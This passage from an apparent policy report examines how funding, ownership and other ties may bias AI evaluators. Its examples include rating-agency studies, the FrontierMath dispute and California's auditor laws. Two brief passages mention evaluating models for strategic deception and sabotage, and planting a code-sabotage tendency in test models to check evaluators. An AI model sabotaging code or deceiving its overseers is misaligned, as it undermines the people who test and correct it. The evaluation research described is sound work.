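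Later research found an advantage for ratings that investors pay for. *Estimating the Costs of Issuer-Paid Credit Ratings* (Cornaggia and Cornaggia, 2013) compared Moody's, which is paid by issuers, with Rapid Ratings, which charges subscribers. Moody's ratings were more stable but slower to identify default risk, even after an adjustment for Moody's reluctance to change them. Rapid Ratings also ranked borrowers more accurately by risk. The two agencies differ in other ways too, so who pays them may explain only part of the gap.

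The gap between investor-paid and issuer-paid rating agencies can also change. In *An empirical analysis of changes in the relative timeliness*, Berwart, Guidolin and Milidonis (2019) examined which kind of agency tended to change its ratings first. Investor-paid agencies had led, but their lead weakened after American regulatory reforms between 2002 and 2006, and each kind then influenced the other. Issuers still paid the agencies that had lagged. Regulation may therefore be able to improve an evaluator's work without changing who pays, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes.

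### Selling the client something else

A rating agency can also earn money from an issuer by selling it consulting or software. Since 2010, Indian agencies have had to disclose how much of their revenue from each issuer comes from services other than ratings. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2015) used these disclosures to compare the ratings that different agencies gave the same issuer in the same year.

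Baghai and Becker found that a credit rating agency that sold an issuer other services rated that issuer 0.3 notches higher than competing agencies did. A notch is one step on the rating scale, such as from AA to AA+. The difference was larger for issuers that spent more. Among issuers with the same rating, those that had bought other services were also more likely to default within a year. If the agencies had given these clients higher ratings simply because they knew them better, the clients should not have defaulted more often.

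The services were not randomly assigned, and the effect of 0.3 notches is modest. But the study comes closest to Accenture's position at Anthropic, since Accenture both evaluates Anthropic and promotes its products. The study also weakens the case for relying on disclosure, because the agencies had to publish these ties throughout the period and still gave better ratings to the clients that bought more. Disclosure may have reduced the bias, but the study can't test this because it has no comparable figures from before the rule.

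### An owner in common

Ownership is harder to study because most rating agencies have no shareholders in common with the companies they rate. Moody's became an exception when it listed on the stock market in 2000. Two investment companies, Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors, together held about 23.5 per cent of its shares from 2001 to 2010, and both also owned shares in companies whose bonds Moody's rated. Their position was much like that of the cloud provider in the opening example.

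*Does it matter who owns Moody's?* (Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou, 2015) compares Moody's first ratings of 9,550 new bonds with S&P's ratings of the same bonds. Relative to S&P, Moody's was 0.467 notches more generous to companies in which its two big shareholders had important investments. The difference grew with the size of the investment and how long the shareholder had held it. When both agencies made the same downgrade to one of these companies' bonds, Moody's took 71 days longer. The agencies did not differ in how quickly they made upgrades.

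Issuers pay both Moody's and S&P, so payment alone is unlikely to explain the gap. Moody's had not favoured the same companies before its listing, and Kedia and colleagues found no sign that the companies it favoured had a lower estimated risk of default. Both findings make it less likely that Moody's was simply recognising Berkshire's and Davis's skill at picking sound companies.

It is much less clear how the favour came about. The shareholders' big investments were public knowledge, so Moody's staff could have worked out for themselves which ratings mattered to them. Kedia and colleagues suggest several ways the shareholders' interests might have reached analysts but do not establish which ones did. This is also a working paper about one agency and two shareholders. Its evidence on S&P is even more limited because it rests on one investor, Goldman Sachs, which was a large and stable shareholder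 of S&P's parent company for only three quarters.

Even so, the result matters for designing a separation rule. Berkshire held 16.4 per cent of Moody's on average and Davis 6.9 per cent. A rule that only stopped one company from controlling both an evaluator and a developer would have permitted both minority stakes. The FRONTIER Act's ban on financial interests between an auditor and its client would also have permitted them.

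Older research gives some support to functional separation, which divides staff inside a firm. Griffin and Tang (2011), whom Duflo and colleagues cite, compared two teams at one rating agency that judged complex bundles of debt. The team that monitored existing ratings was more accurate than the more business-minded team that issued them. Distance from sales seems to have helped even though both teams had the same owner. But an accurate internal team protects investors only if the agency publishes that team's view.

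Adding competitors may make matters worse. Kedia and colleagues report that Becker and Milbourn (2011) found lower-quality ratings from both Moody's and S&P as competition from a third agency, Fitch, grew. That fits the critics' warning that licensed verifiers would compete to be lenient.

### Bias that an auditor does not notice

Auditors in Gujarat who recorded readings they never took knew the readings were false. Financial auditors may be less aware that their reports are wrong. Duflo and colleagues cite two papers by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others, from 1997 and 2002, which suggest that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. If so, threatening punishment might do little, because an auditor who sincerely believes a lenient conclusion sees nothing to correct.

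The Gujarat trial is some evidence against the strongest form of this view. The same firms reported more truthfully when their incentives changed, so any attachment they had to their clients could be overcome. But a pollution meter leaves little room for interpretation, whereas an accountant has to judge whether a customer will probably pay an overdue bill, and two honest accountants can disagree about that.

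AI evaluators make many decisions like the accountant's. They may have to judge whether a misleading answer was deception or confusion, or whether a few failures in a thousand attempts are tolerable. An embedded assessor makes these decisions after weeks among the people who built the model. Unconscious bias therefore seems a more serious risk in AI than in pollution testing. An accuracy bonus would be less useful against it, because there is often no agreed answer to reward. It would help more if a second evaluator who has never met the developer's staff reviewed the same evidence.

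### The FrontierMath case

The best-documented dispute over money in AI evaluation concerns FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI announced in November 2024. The problems were new and unpublished, so models could not have been trained on them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved 25.2 per cent of them, compared with a previous best of 2.0 per cent, as The Decoder reported. The same day, Epoch AI added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support.

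OpenAI had paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. A contractor who had worked on the problems complained about the funding in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed, and many did not know who was paying. To prevent leaks, they had signed agreements to keep the problems secret and avoided even discussing them by email. Many assumed that no AI company would see the answers.

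Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* reported that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 problems whose solutions it would withhold from OpenAI. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems and solutions with anyone else.

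The contract also barred Epoch AI from revealing OpenAI's involvement without OpenAI's permission. Epoch AI asked for permission before the November announcement and received it only shortly before the launch of o3. Even then, it did not explain who owned the problems or who could see them. Fortune (2025) reported that Epoch AI's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, apologised and said that it should have negotiated harder. Epoch AI could still have told its contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, so the contract did not fully excuse its silence. It told some of them, but not systematically, and did not name OpenAI.

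Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems. OpenAI has said it did not use them to guide o3's development. Several readers urged Epoch AI to get the agreement in writing. One contributor replied that a written agreement would not be very reassuring, since it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept to it.

Epoch AI was probably not desperate for the money. A commenter on the post estimated from job advertisements that the benchmark had cost between $400,000 and $2 million, while Epoch AI lists about $13 million in gifts received by April 2024 from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving. Epoch AI still accepted a contract that let its client decide when the public could learn of the conflict of interest, although funding from several sources makes it easier to refuse bad terms.

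### Did the money change the scores?

In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the released version of o3 and scored it at about 10 per cent, far below OpenAI's figure. Dataconomy (2025) gives several innocent explanations for the gap. OpenAI had said that its higher score came from letting the model use a great deal of computing power, and it had also published a lower score that matched Epoch AI's result. The released model was also a different version, tuned for use in products. A smaller model, o3-mini, showed a similar gap. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* notes that OpenAI reported 32 per cent when o3-mini could run Python code, while Epoch AI got 11 per cent with its own software around the model.

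These gaps show how much a score depends on the tester's set-up. They also support a proposal by Kalkar and colleagues that a verifier's finding should apply only to the exact version it assessed. They do not show that OpenAI cheated or that Epoch AI favoured OpenAI, which had paid for the test. Epoch AI published a much lower figure than OpenAI did.

A better check compares the scores of OpenAI's models on problems whose solutions OpenAI holds with their scores on problems whose solutions it has never had. If the models had learned the answers, they should do worse on the second set. Epoch AI published such figures for GPT-5 Pro (*FrontierMath Tier 4*), GPT-5.2 Pro (*New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*) and GPT-5.4 Pro (*GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*). Tier 4 is the hardest group of FrontierMath problems.

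| Model | Problems | Solved where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved where it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro (two runs combined) | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |

In Tier 4, the models did better on problems that OpenAI had never seen. In Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro did somewhat worse on the held-out set, but Epoch AI found that neither this difference nor the model's Tier 4 difference was statistically significant. So there is no good evidence that access to the solutions inflated OpenAI's scores, though the samples are small and the two sets may not be equally hard.

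Several commenters on the LessWrong post raised a subtler advantage that the comparison also can't detect. OpenAI could test many experimental models on the problems and keep the training methods that worked best. That would improve its models' mathematics in general, so their scores would rise on the held-out problems too. Rivals without access to the problems could not do the same, so OpenAI would have had this advantage even if Epoch AI marked every answer impartially.

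In November 2026 OpenAI still had exclusive access to part of the benchmark, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Epoch AI had released a new version in June that dealt with errors in 42 per cent of the problems. Those errors could have distorted scores even without a conflict of interest. For a newer collection, described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI charges for access to the programs that check answers and has committed to offering that access on uniform terms and never exclusively. Epoch AI still takes developers' money, but under those terms no developer can buy an advantage over the others.

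### Comparing developers, paid evaluators and unpaid ones

xAI, another developer, paid Epoch AI to assess the mathematical ability of its Grok 4 model. Epoch AI kept editorial control, and Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* criticises its client in public. xAI had reported higher scores with a coding tool on competitions that people are supposed to do by hand. It had also marked its own model's proofs in a harder competition, the USAMO, without saying much about how. Epoch AI's reviewer examined one of those proofs and was inclined to mark it more harshly. The overall verdict was still fairly positive, and the article invites other developers to buy the same service.

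The article also cites MathArena, a third party whose markers do not know which model wrote which answer. MathArena gave Grok 4 either 12 or 21 per cent on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, depending on the prompt. xAI's best-known claim, 62 per cent, was for a more powerful version, Grok 4 Heavy, on a different competition, the USAMO, so comparing the scores can't establish whether the developer, the paid evaluator or the outside marker was most generous. Epoch AI's frankness does show that a paid evaluator can embarrass its client, at least over benchmark charts, but a finding that might delay the model's release would be a harder test of that frankness.

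To isolate the effect of payment, researchers would need to give several evaluators the same version of a model, with the same access and the same number of days. They should plant a flaw in some of the models, such as a tendency to sabotage code in certain circumstances. Like the repeat readings in Gujarat, the planted flaw would give the researchers a right answer to check reports against. Each outside evaluator would test some models for a fee from a developer that could hire it again, and others for the same fee from a pool that assigned the work at random. Comparing each evaluator's reports under the two arrangements would keep differences in skill between evaluators from affecting the result. The developer's own team would also test the models, and some unpaid evaluators could too.

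If the two arrangements differed as much as they did in Gujarat, where false reports of compliance fell from about 29 per cent to about 6 per cent, such a study would need roughly 40 assessments of flawed models under each for a simple comparison. If the rate fell only to 15 per cent, it would need well over 100 under each. Because there are so few AI evaluators, each would have to do many assessments and might start to guess which models the researchers had tampered with.

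To test the effect of ownership separately, researchers could compare evaluators that share an investor with the developer against evaluators that do not, holding the fee and the method of selection constant. Researchers cannot assign shareholders at random, so their best chance may come when a cloud provider buys into an evaluator that has already published many assessments. They could then check whether the evaluator's findings about the provider's other investments became more favorable, as Kedia and colleagues did for Moody's ratings after Moody's went public.

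### What remains unmeasured

Of the six ties between evaluators and developers, revenue has the strongest evidence of an effect on what evaluators report, and the bias is clearest where the evaluator also sells its client other services. The evidence on ownership comes mainly from one working paper, but that paper studies a situation very close to the one at issue here, in which an evaluator and the firm it evaluates share an owner. In Gujarat, the way evaluators were selected changed at the same time as everything else, so the separate effect of selection is unknown.

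The evidence on the other three ties is much weaker. FrontierMath shows that a client that controls publication can keep a conflict of interest hidden, but a single case can't show how often this happens. The bond studies suggest that a paying client may share more information, but they don't measure what an evaluator will leave out to keep its access. None of this research tests whether people go easier on a company they used to work for or hope to join.

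## How independence rules are enforced

Epoch AI's contract with OpenAI barred it from revealing who had paid for FrontierMath until OpenAI agreed. A law could forbid such secrecy, but an official would still have to find out about the payment. Often only the evaluator and the developer know about a tie between them, and neither gains by reporting it. An independence rule therefore works only if someone else can discover a breach and has a reason to look.

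### Six tools, from weakest to strongest

| Tool | What it requires | Who might detect a breach, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The evaluator reveals its funders, owners and other business with the developer | Journalists, rivals or employees who know of a tie the evaluator left out |
| Registration | The evaluator gives a public body its details before it starts work | The registrar or a registered competitor, by spotting an unregistered firm's advertising |
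| Ban on certain ties | The evaluator turns down clients in which it has an interest | An official who compares client lists with ownership records, or an insider |
| Waiting period | Staff wait before assessing a former employer or joining a client | Colleagues, or anyone who looks up a person's career |
| Licence withdrawal | The evaluator stops work if it is no longer independent | The licensor, through reports, inspections and repeated tests |
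| Fines | The evaluator or the developer pays for a breach | A regulator or prosecutor with the power to demand documents |

The ranking is rough, because a fine can be anything from $500 to a share of a company's worldwide revenue. The stronger tools depend on the weaker ones, since an agency can't withdraw a licence over a shareholding it doesn't know about. Waiting periods are probably the easiest to police, because people list their jobs on LinkedIn. Consulting contracts are much harder to police, because both parties usually keep them confidential.

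Repeating tests partly avoids this problem. In Gujarat, a second reading exposed a false report without anyone having to learn how the auditor and the factory were connected. A licensor could repeat a model test in the same way, but it could not repeat most of an audit.

### What California forbids

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. The first (reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405*, 2026) creates a public registry. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The second (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) adds a voluntary upper tier of auditors with proven expertise in AI risk, designated as independent verification organizations. The state's Government Operations Agency runs both schemes and will make the designations.

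Neither California law requires a developer to hire an auditor. SB 813 explicitly rules out such a duty, and AB 1405 regulates only the auditors. Connecticut's pilot for verification organisations is also voluntary, so developers in either state can avoid a difficult auditor by choosing not to be audited.

The broadest of AB 1405's three main rules on auditors' ties forbids an audit when the auditor has any interest or connection, financial or otherwise, that a reasonable person would expect to weaken its independence or objectivity. A reasonable fee for the audit does not by itself count as such an interest. The rule goes further than the audit clause in the federal FRONTIER Act, which covers only financial interests that the auditor and the developer hold in each other. Because AB 1405's rule is not limited to interests in the client, it could plausibly apply to an auditor whose shareholder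 also owns part of the developer.

The rule gives no percentage or list of examples. Accenture could argue that promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies would not impair its judgement of Anthropic, and a critic could argue that it would. The agency may adopt further professional standards on independence, which could set a maximum shareholding or a limit on other business. Until it does, each auditor will decide for itself what is reasonable.

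The second rule stops auditors from reviewing their own work. An auditor may not assess a system, process or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client. This would be a problem for Goodfire if it debugged an OpenAI model and then audited the result. It is less clear whether the rule would apply if Apollo audited a developer that monitored its coding agents with Watcher, Apollo's own product. Apollo designed Watcher, but it could say it did so for the market and not for that client.

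The third rule bars an auditor from assigning anyone who worked for the client in the preceding 12 months and had material responsibility for, or a material part in, the subject of the audit. An engineer who left Anthropic's security team in March could not audit Anthropic's security until the following March, but someone who left its sales team could do so immediately, even if they were still loyal to the company.

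The rule is much weaker for auditors who go to work for developers. Earlier versions of AB 1405 would have stopped auditors from accepting a job with a client within 12 months of completing an audit. The enacted law stops individuals from seeking, negotiating or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit. An auditor could sign a favorable report and ask the developer for a job a few days later. A longer ban would have made recruitment harder in a field with very few qualified people, but the final version does little to stop an auditor from favoring a client in the hope of a later job.

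These rules apply to less evaluation work than the word "audit" suggests, because a covered audit checks the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. An assessment of whether OpenAI had followed the safety framework it must publish under California's SB 53 would qualify. A test of whether a model could help a novice make a pathogen probably would not, and neither would most of the work that METR and SecureBio do. The audits that Illinois requires would presumably not qualify either, because registrants must list the California laws under which they work.

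### Who would find out

AB 1405 requires an auditor that registers to provide its business name and contact details, a list of the laws it works under, its certifications, a short description of its services and its standard operating procedure. It does not require the auditor to name its owners, funders or clients. The auditor has 90 days to report any change that materially affects the accuracy or completeness of what the agency has published about it. If a cloud provider bought a fifth of the auditor's shares, the published details might all remain accurate, so the auditor would have nothing to report.

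The audit report must describe the limits of the audit, including gaps in the evidence and anything the auditor did not assess. But the auditor delivers the report to its client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the agency. Employees of the auditor and the developer would therefore be best placed to notice a lenient audit.

Under AB 1405, an auditor may not prevent its staff from reporting suspected breaches to the attorney general, the labor commissioner or the agency, or retaliate against those who do. Anyone can submit a misconduct report on the agency's website. The agency may investigate after receiving a report, but the law does not provide for routine inspections or for audits to be repeated.

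AB 1405 has no fines of its own, but if the agency confirms a breach, it can remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general or another enforcement authority. It must first explain its reasons and give the auditor a reasonable chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. A chance to correct the problem is much less suited to a biased audit than to a missed form, because selling the offending shares afterwards doesn't change what the auditor chose to overlook.

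Licensed accountants, by contrast, count as meeting the law's independence standards if they follow their profession's own rules, and the California Board of Accountancy investigates any breach. This may be stricter, since an accountant found to have broken the rules could lose a licence that also matters to their other work. It also means a large accounting firm and a small AI nonprofit could do the same audit under different independence rules.

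SB 813 requires somewhat more of auditors that want a designation. When it sets its criteria, the agency must consider whether an applicant manages its conflicts of interest and is independent, in its operations and management, of the company it assesses and that company's affiliates. The applicant may accept market-rate fees, provided they do not depend on the result. Each designated organisation must also report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any changes to its governance policies or funding that are relevant to its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation, so the agency might not learn of a new funder for a year.

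The 2025 version of the bill went further, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). The attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms, written their conflict-of-interest rules and received their annual reports. The state could have revoked a designation if a material change compromised the body's independence. If one of these bodies had certified a model that later hurt someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

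The enacted law omits the clause on material change. Instead, the agency must write procedures for suspending or ending a designation that take account of conflicts of interest that impair independence. The agency could still remove an organisation after a takeover, but it would have to decide when a new owner creates a conflict. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would make revocation compulsory.

The presumption of reasonable care is also gone. An audit that follows the state's standards is now "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. A law firm's guide on Mondaq suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could also hurt the developer, because a report showing that it knew about a weakness and did not fix it would be relevant evidence. Companies may therefore be less willing to volunteer for an audit than the law's supporters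 hope, especially if they suspect that it will reveal a problem.

### The governor's deadlines

Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom brought forward some of their dates. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) sets two new deadlines for the agency:

| Step | Deadline in the law | Deadline in the order |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the application rules and criteria for verification organisations | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
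| Open the registry of auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Stop unregistered firms from conducting covered audits | 1 January 2029 | No change |

The Mondaq guide gives both May and December 2027 for the registry, but the order gives December. Since the order doesn't change the start of the ban, the registry will operate for about 13 months before anyone has to join it. Most firms that register early will do so because they want a credential to show clients.

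Newsom also ordered the agency to recommend stronger laws by 16 November. He asked it to consider embedding verification organisations inside every large frontier developer, and having them verify the safety frameworks and risk assessments that developers file with the state. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* dates the agency's report to 16 November, and the governor's office announced it two days later.

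The report's plan would replace the voluntary scheme with a compulsory one. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, and developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. UA.News reports that verifiers would give state regulators their unredacted findings. Gillian Hadfield was one of four outside experts who advised on the report, and its division of work between the state and independent verifiers is close to the one in her regulatory market proposal.

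CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* describes two proposals that would strengthen enforcement. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that was no longer independent or technically competent. It would also consider assigning verifiers to evaluations, so that developers could not choose their own. Rif Saurous of METR had told a state senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. Assignment by the state would remove much of that pressure.

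None of this is binding yet. Legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with them. Becerra singled out incident reporting and the power to shut models down. Independent verification may therefore have to wait, although someone will need to identify dangerous models before the state can order them offline.

### The software industry's objection

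Software companies have argued that AI auditing is too young for rules like these. The New York Times reported in 2023 that BSA, a trade association whose members include Microsoft, opposed New York City's law on hiring software because it considered independent audits unfeasible. The field had no agreed standards or professional oversight bodies, BSA argued. If two competent auditors can reach opposite conclusions about the same system, a compulsory audit may be expensive and show little about the system.

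The lack of mature standards is a good argument against requiring audits, but a weaker one against rules on who may conduct them. People can identify an auditor that owns shares in its client or used to run the department under review without a technical standard for AI safety. AB 1405 also requires auditors to follow recognised industry standards only where appropriate ones exist. Companies are already buying assessments and citing them in public, so waiting for the field to mature would leave customers relying on auditors whose ties to those companies nobody has checked.

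SB 813 is more exposed to industry influence. The agency must decide by May 2027 what makes an auditor competent, and it has to convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The engineers know the technology, but their employers may have to satisfy the criteria the groups suggest. Hadfield and Clark criticized the committees that write international standards for the same reason.

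Cost is another difficulty. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version of the registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The enacted law lets the agency charge fees up to the reasonable cost of running the scheme. If 50 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Accenture could easily afford this, but a nonprofit with a dozen staff might stop auditing. The legislature could avoid this by paying part of the cost from general taxes, which would also keep the agency from depending on the firms it polices.

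### European rules

The European Union has more detailed rules on independence, but the strictest ones don't apply to frontier models as such. Under the EU AI Act, some high-risk AI systems will need approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a member state authorises to check products against EU law. Article 31 requires the notified body to be independent of the company that makes the system, its competitors and any other "operator", such as a distributor, with an economic interest in the system. If a cloud provider sold a developer's high-risk system to European customers, a notified body would have to be independent of the cloud provider to approve the system.

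That comes closer than any of the American rules to covering a common owner. A notified body and its senior managers also may not help to design, develop, market or use high-risk AI systems, or offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. A national authority checks that the body meets these conditions before authorising it. If the authority later has reason to doubt this, it must investigate and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The European Commission can investigate as well. A notified body that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

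Most makers of high-risk systems will be able to assess their own products, and a general-purpose model is not a high-risk system merely because it is powerful. Developers of the most capable models have separate duties and can show they are meeting them by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it.

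Signatories commit to having qualified independent evaluators test their models for each systemic risk, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the independent tests only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and could not find any. The developer chooses the evaluators and must explain the choice in a report to the EU's AI Office, or justify using none.

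The AI Office therefore learns of a missing evaluator from the developer, which improves on California's scheme, where no one has to report that an audit did not take place. The second exception is the weakness, because there are few qualified evaluators and a developer that offers poor access or a short timetable may find no suitable one willing to do the work. The AI Office would have to judge whether the search was genuine. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaching the AI Act itself, but leaving the code isn't a breach if the developer can show compliance in another way.

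Europe's most specific rules on auditors come from a law about social media and search engines. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have no conflict of interest with the platform or any company connected to it. In particular:

- It may not have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards.
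- It may not audit the same platform under the Act for more than ten years in a row.
- Its fee may not depend on the result.

The audit report includes a declaration of the auditor's interests. The platform sends the report to the Commission and later publishes it with confidential information redacted. The Commission can demand information directly from the auditor and fine it up to 1 per cent of its turnover for a misleading answer. It can also fine the platform up to 6 per cent of worldwide turnover for breaching the platform's duties under the Act.

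The platform's own legal liability matters most here. The platform must hire an independent auditor, so it breaks the law if it hires one that isn't independent, and its lawyers have a reason to check the auditor's independence before hiring it. In California the duty falls on the auditor alone, and AB 1405 sets no penalty for a developer that knowingly hires an auditor that isn't independent.

Even Article 37 might not disqualify Accenture, because promoting a client's products to other businesses is arguably not a service related to the matters under audit. The general ban on conflicts of interest might disqualify it, if the Commission interpreted the ban that way. The platform also still selects and pays its auditor, so the auditor has an incentive to keep a valuable client happy for up to ten years.

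### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bans the use of certain automated tools to choose job applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

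The city's definition of an independent auditor resembles California's. An auditor does not qualify if it helped to use, develop or distribute the tool. During the audit, it also cannot have an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor, or a direct or material indirect financial interest in either. An investment held through another company could plausibly count as indirect. The city therefore had a reasonable written rule on ownership from the start.

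In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 18 audit reports (less than 5 per cent of employers) and 13 notices telling applicants about their rights (just over 3 per cent).

The other 95 per cent didn't necessarily break the law, because an employer needs an audit only if its software substantially assists or replaces a human decision, and the employer itself judges whether it does. A company whose managers glance at the software's scores before deciding for themselves can conclude that the law does not apply. Wright and colleagues call the outcome "null compliance" because an outsider who finds no report can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has decided that it is exempt or doesn't use such a tool.

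The New York State Comptroller's audit of December 2025 found out more, because its staff checked the regulator's work. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and received only two about hiring tools between July 2023 and June 2025. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, three quarters of the calls about these tools failed to reach the department. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

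The 17 cases are potential breaches, and 32 companies are a small sample. But both teams reviewed the same companies, so differences between employers can't explain the gap between their findings. Two complaints in two years are weak evidence that employers were obeying the law, because applicants seldom know that software has scored them, and those who do are unlikely to ask whether an auditor has tested it.

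A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500 each, and each day of using an unaudited tool counts as a separate violation. An employer that used one for a year could owe nearly $550,000. But if the chance of a penalty were 1 in 500, the expected cost would be about $1,100, probably less than the price of an audit.

Local Law 144 is better evidence about complaints than about conflicts of interest. Neither Wright and colleagues nor the comptroller established whether the auditors who published reports were independent, and a hiring tool is much easier to test than a frontier model. There are also far fewer frontier developers than employers in New York, so a California official could call every developer in a day and ask who had audited it. Journalists also watch these developers closely.

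Finding out who owns the auditors would take more work, and AB 1405 relies on complaints, as New York does. The agency could partly fix this by using its power to make regulations that are reasonably necessary to carry out the law. Before the registry opens in December 2027, it could require auditors to name their major shareholders, funders and clients when they register, and to report changes within the same 90 days. It could then compare the lists without waiting for an employee to complain.

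## Deals that join cloud providers, developers and evaluators

If the agency compared such lists today, it would find that Anthropic has invested in Goodfire, one of OpenAI's embedded assessors. It would also find that a cloud company owns AI testing software, and that accounting firms have a commercial interest in the models they may soon be asked to audit.

Ties like these form in four ways. One company can buy another outright, as OpenAI did with Promptfoo, or buy part of it, as Meta did with Scale AI. A third firm can invest in both a developer and an evaluator, giving them a common owner. An evaluator can come to depend on a developer or cloud provider for computing power, free credits or sales, even if nobody has bought its shares.

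Most of the firms that have changed hands are toolmakers, which sell software that other companies use to test their own AI products. Those customers usually keep the results private. METR and Apollo Research, by contrast, publish their own judgement of a developer's models. Apollo's *Scheming research*, for example, includes a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for strategic deception and sabotage. A developer that bought Apollo would gain influence over findings that the public relies on. Buying a toolmaker gives a developer influence over which tests thousands of other companies run, which threatens safety less directly but is harder to notice.

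### The deals to December 2026

Forrester's *Securing AI's M&A Feeding Frenzy Is On* gives the prices for most of the security companies' purchases below, and several of these prices are estimates. Most of the purchase dates come from Security Careers Help, a small website.

| Announced | Firm | Main work | Buyer or investor | Price or stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Robust Intelligence | Checking AI models | Cisco | About $500 million |
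| March 2025 | Weights & Biases | Tracking training, evaluating applications | CoreWeave | Not disclosed |
| April 2025 | Goodfire | Analysing models' internal workings | Anthropic | Minority stake, reportedly $1 million |
| April 2025 | Protect AI | AI security | Palo Alto Networks | $650 million |
| May 2025 | Apex Security | AI security | Tenable | About $105 million |
| June 2025 | Scale AI | Training data, model evaluation | Meta | $14.3 billion for 49% |
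| June 2025 | Invariant Labs | Security for AI agents | Snyk | Not disclosed |
| August 2025 | Prompt Security | Monitoring staff's use of AI | SentinelOne | About $250 million |
| September 2025 | Statsig | Experiments on software products | OpenAI | $1.1 billion in shares |
| September 2025 | Aim Security | AI governance | Cato Networks | $300–350 million |
| September 2025 | CalypsoAI | Defences for running models | F5 | $180 million |
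| September 2025 | Lakera | Safeguards for models and agents | Check Point | About $300 million |
| September 2025 | Pangea | Detecting attacks on AI | CrowdStrike | $260 million |
| November 2025 | SPLX | Attack tests for AI | Zscaler | Not disclosed |
| December 2025 | Chatterbox Labs | Model testing and safeguards | Red Hat | Not disclosed |
| January 2026 | Faculty | AI consulting and safety testing | Accenture | Not disclosed |
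| March 2026 | Promptfoo | Testing AI applications | OpenAI | Not disclosed |
| June 2026 | Virtue AI | Attack tests and safeguards | Meta, which hired the team | Not disclosed |

Cybersecurity companies made ten of these eighteen deals. They don't train frontier models, so their purchases hardly affect the separation of developers from evaluators. Any bias may even favor publicizing AI's weaknesses, since these companies sell protection against them. Such deals are also a small share of the security industry's total. SecurityWeek tracked 426 security deals in 2025, of which 13 involved AI companies, up from eight in 2024.

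CoreWeave's purchase of Weights & Biases comes closer to the opening example. CoreWeave rents out computing power and says that nine of the ten leading model providers trust it. Weights & Biases makes software that helps engineers train models and evaluate and monitor the applications built on them, according to Orrick's *Weights & Biases to be Acquired by CoreWeave* (2025). Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* reports that CoreWeave promised customers they could still choose any infrastructure provider and any model. But Weights & Biases doesn't issue public opinions on whether a model is safe, so its customers probably have more reason to worry that the software will steer them towards CoreWeave's machines than that it will approve a dangerous model.

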